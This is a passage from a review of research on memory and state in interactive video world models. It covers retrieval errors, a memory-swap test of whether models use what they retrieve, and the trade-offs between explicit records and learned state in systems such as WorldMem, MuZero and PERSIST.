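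Even a change that the camera recorded can disappear. *From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a player who demolishes a building and later returns to the site. The memory holds views of the site from before and after the demolition, and if the system retrieves an earlier one, the building reappears intact. Some systems avoid similar problems by leaving people and vehicles out of the memory, but that does not help when the scenery changes.

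A map can also preserve mistakes. When a video model does not move the camera exactly as instructed, a system that assumes it did will put the new views in the wrong position. *GSExplorer* (2026) notes that merging these views into a map can make the misalignment permanent. Its system instead estimates the camera's position from the generated video and filters out inconsistent parts before updating the map.

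### Does the memory's content matter?

Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, tested whether a model depends on what its memory contains. They replaced the retrieved memory with a different one just before the model used it and changed nothing else. If S(v) is the quality of the output with memory v, and S₀ is the quality with an empty memory, the share of the benefit that survives is

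ρ(v) = (S(v) − S₀) / (S(correct memory) − S₀).

A test of WorldMem on 1,000 cases measured how closely the generated pixels matched the true frames. A memory from the wrong place in the same session preserved 94.1 per cent of the benefit of the correct memory. A memory from a different session in another kind of landscape, such as desert instead of snow, preserved 43.7 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from the general look of the surroundings, and only about 6 per cent depended on having the right place.

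The pixel measure probably understates how much the right place matters, because it averages over the whole picture, so the colour of the sky and ground counts for far more than a key on a table. Still, the result shows that a rise in average picture quality is weak evidence that a memory tracks individual objects. *Memory Forcing* (2025) found in a comparison that WorldMem retained some information about revisited places but rendered them inaccurately.

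The same method can detect when a model does depend on its memory. SAM 2, a model that traces the outline of a chosen object through a video, scored 0.926 out of 1 with the correct memory and 0.182 with a memory of another object. When an object had disappeared and come back, the wrong memory lowered the score from 0.459 to zero. SAM 2 cannot do its task without a record of which object to trace, whereas a model that generates scenery can often produce a plausible view without the right record.

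### Records against learned state

Some researchers expect learned models to make hand-built records unnecessary. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026) describes a shift from loosely connected modules to single networks trained end to end, and argues that the ability to simulate a world emerges when language, space and time share one system. It concedes that current models often imitate pixel statistics without learning physical principles.

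The best-known success for this side is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play several games better than any human without access to their rules. Zidan and colleagues note that its internal model predicts only what matters for planning. MuZero is therefore strong evidence that a learned state can be useful, but weaker evidence that it is complete. A planner can ignore facts that don't affect its choice of move, while a simulator may have to show them to a user.

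*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) bears more directly on consistency. The task is to locate an object hidden under one of several cups after a video shows them being shuffled. Because the cups are identical, the final frame does not show where the object is. Earlier systems solved the game by writing out the cup's path or calling a separate tracking program. The recurrent model instead tracks the object inside the network. This result supports the idea that models can learn to track state internally, though the researchers added recurrence rather than just making a model larger.

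Learned state also has a practical advantage. Li and colleagues point out that a network can learn a compact state from ordinary video, but learning to predict explicit variables requires recordings with the true values for every frame. Such recordings are scarce, so Li's team collected more than 90 hours of play from *Black Myth: Wukong*, with the state exported from the game's engine. Systems with written rules avoid this problem because they have no transitions to learn. Huang and colleagues extracted the training data for their video model automatically from gameplay footage, and Zhang and colleagues' system needed no further training.

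Invisible causes are a harder problem for learned state. In Li and colleagues' example, the same sword stroke kills or only wounds an opponent, depending on the opponent's remaining health. A model trained to predict images is given identical strokes with different results, and little in the images helps it learn the health value that explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues' pairs of clips show that the difficulty remains even when the prompt includes the hidden value.

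MiniMax-H3's results support both sides. It is a general-purpose video model, yet in *PROWBench*'s short clips it followed a program's instructions about as well as most of the models trained specifically for that task. General training has evidently made models much better at drawing what a program prescribes. It has helped less with deciding what should happen, since the same model got both endings right in under a third of pairs when it had to apply the rule itself. In WRBench, larger models were also no better at returning objects in the right state.

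A system can also keep a learned state separate from the images it generates. According to *From Masks to Worlds* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a complete world model needs a lasting memory alongside the part that generates the world, but the memory is itself a network that updates its state after every action. *Beyond Pixel Histories* (Garcin, Walker and colleagues, 2026) presents a system like this called PERSIST, which represents the space around the user as a 3D grid. One network predicts the whole grid afresh at every step, including the parts behind the camera, another predicts where the camera is, and a third draws the view.

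Because the grid keeps changing, processes can continue out of sight, which stored frames do not allow. Consulting the grid also takes the same amount of computation as the session gets longer, whereas a growing collection of frames becomes harder to search. Garcin and colleagues report better spatial memory and long-run stability than in systems that retrieve past frames, both on quantitative measures and in a user study.

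PERSIST lacks the guarantee that a written rule provides, since nothing prevents the network from predicting that a closed box has opened by itself. The grid also covers only a fixed region around the user, and training required the true 3D layout of every scene, which a game can supply but ordinary video cannot. In Genie 4, Gemini plans events in words and the video model draws them, so a learned model also determines what happens there.
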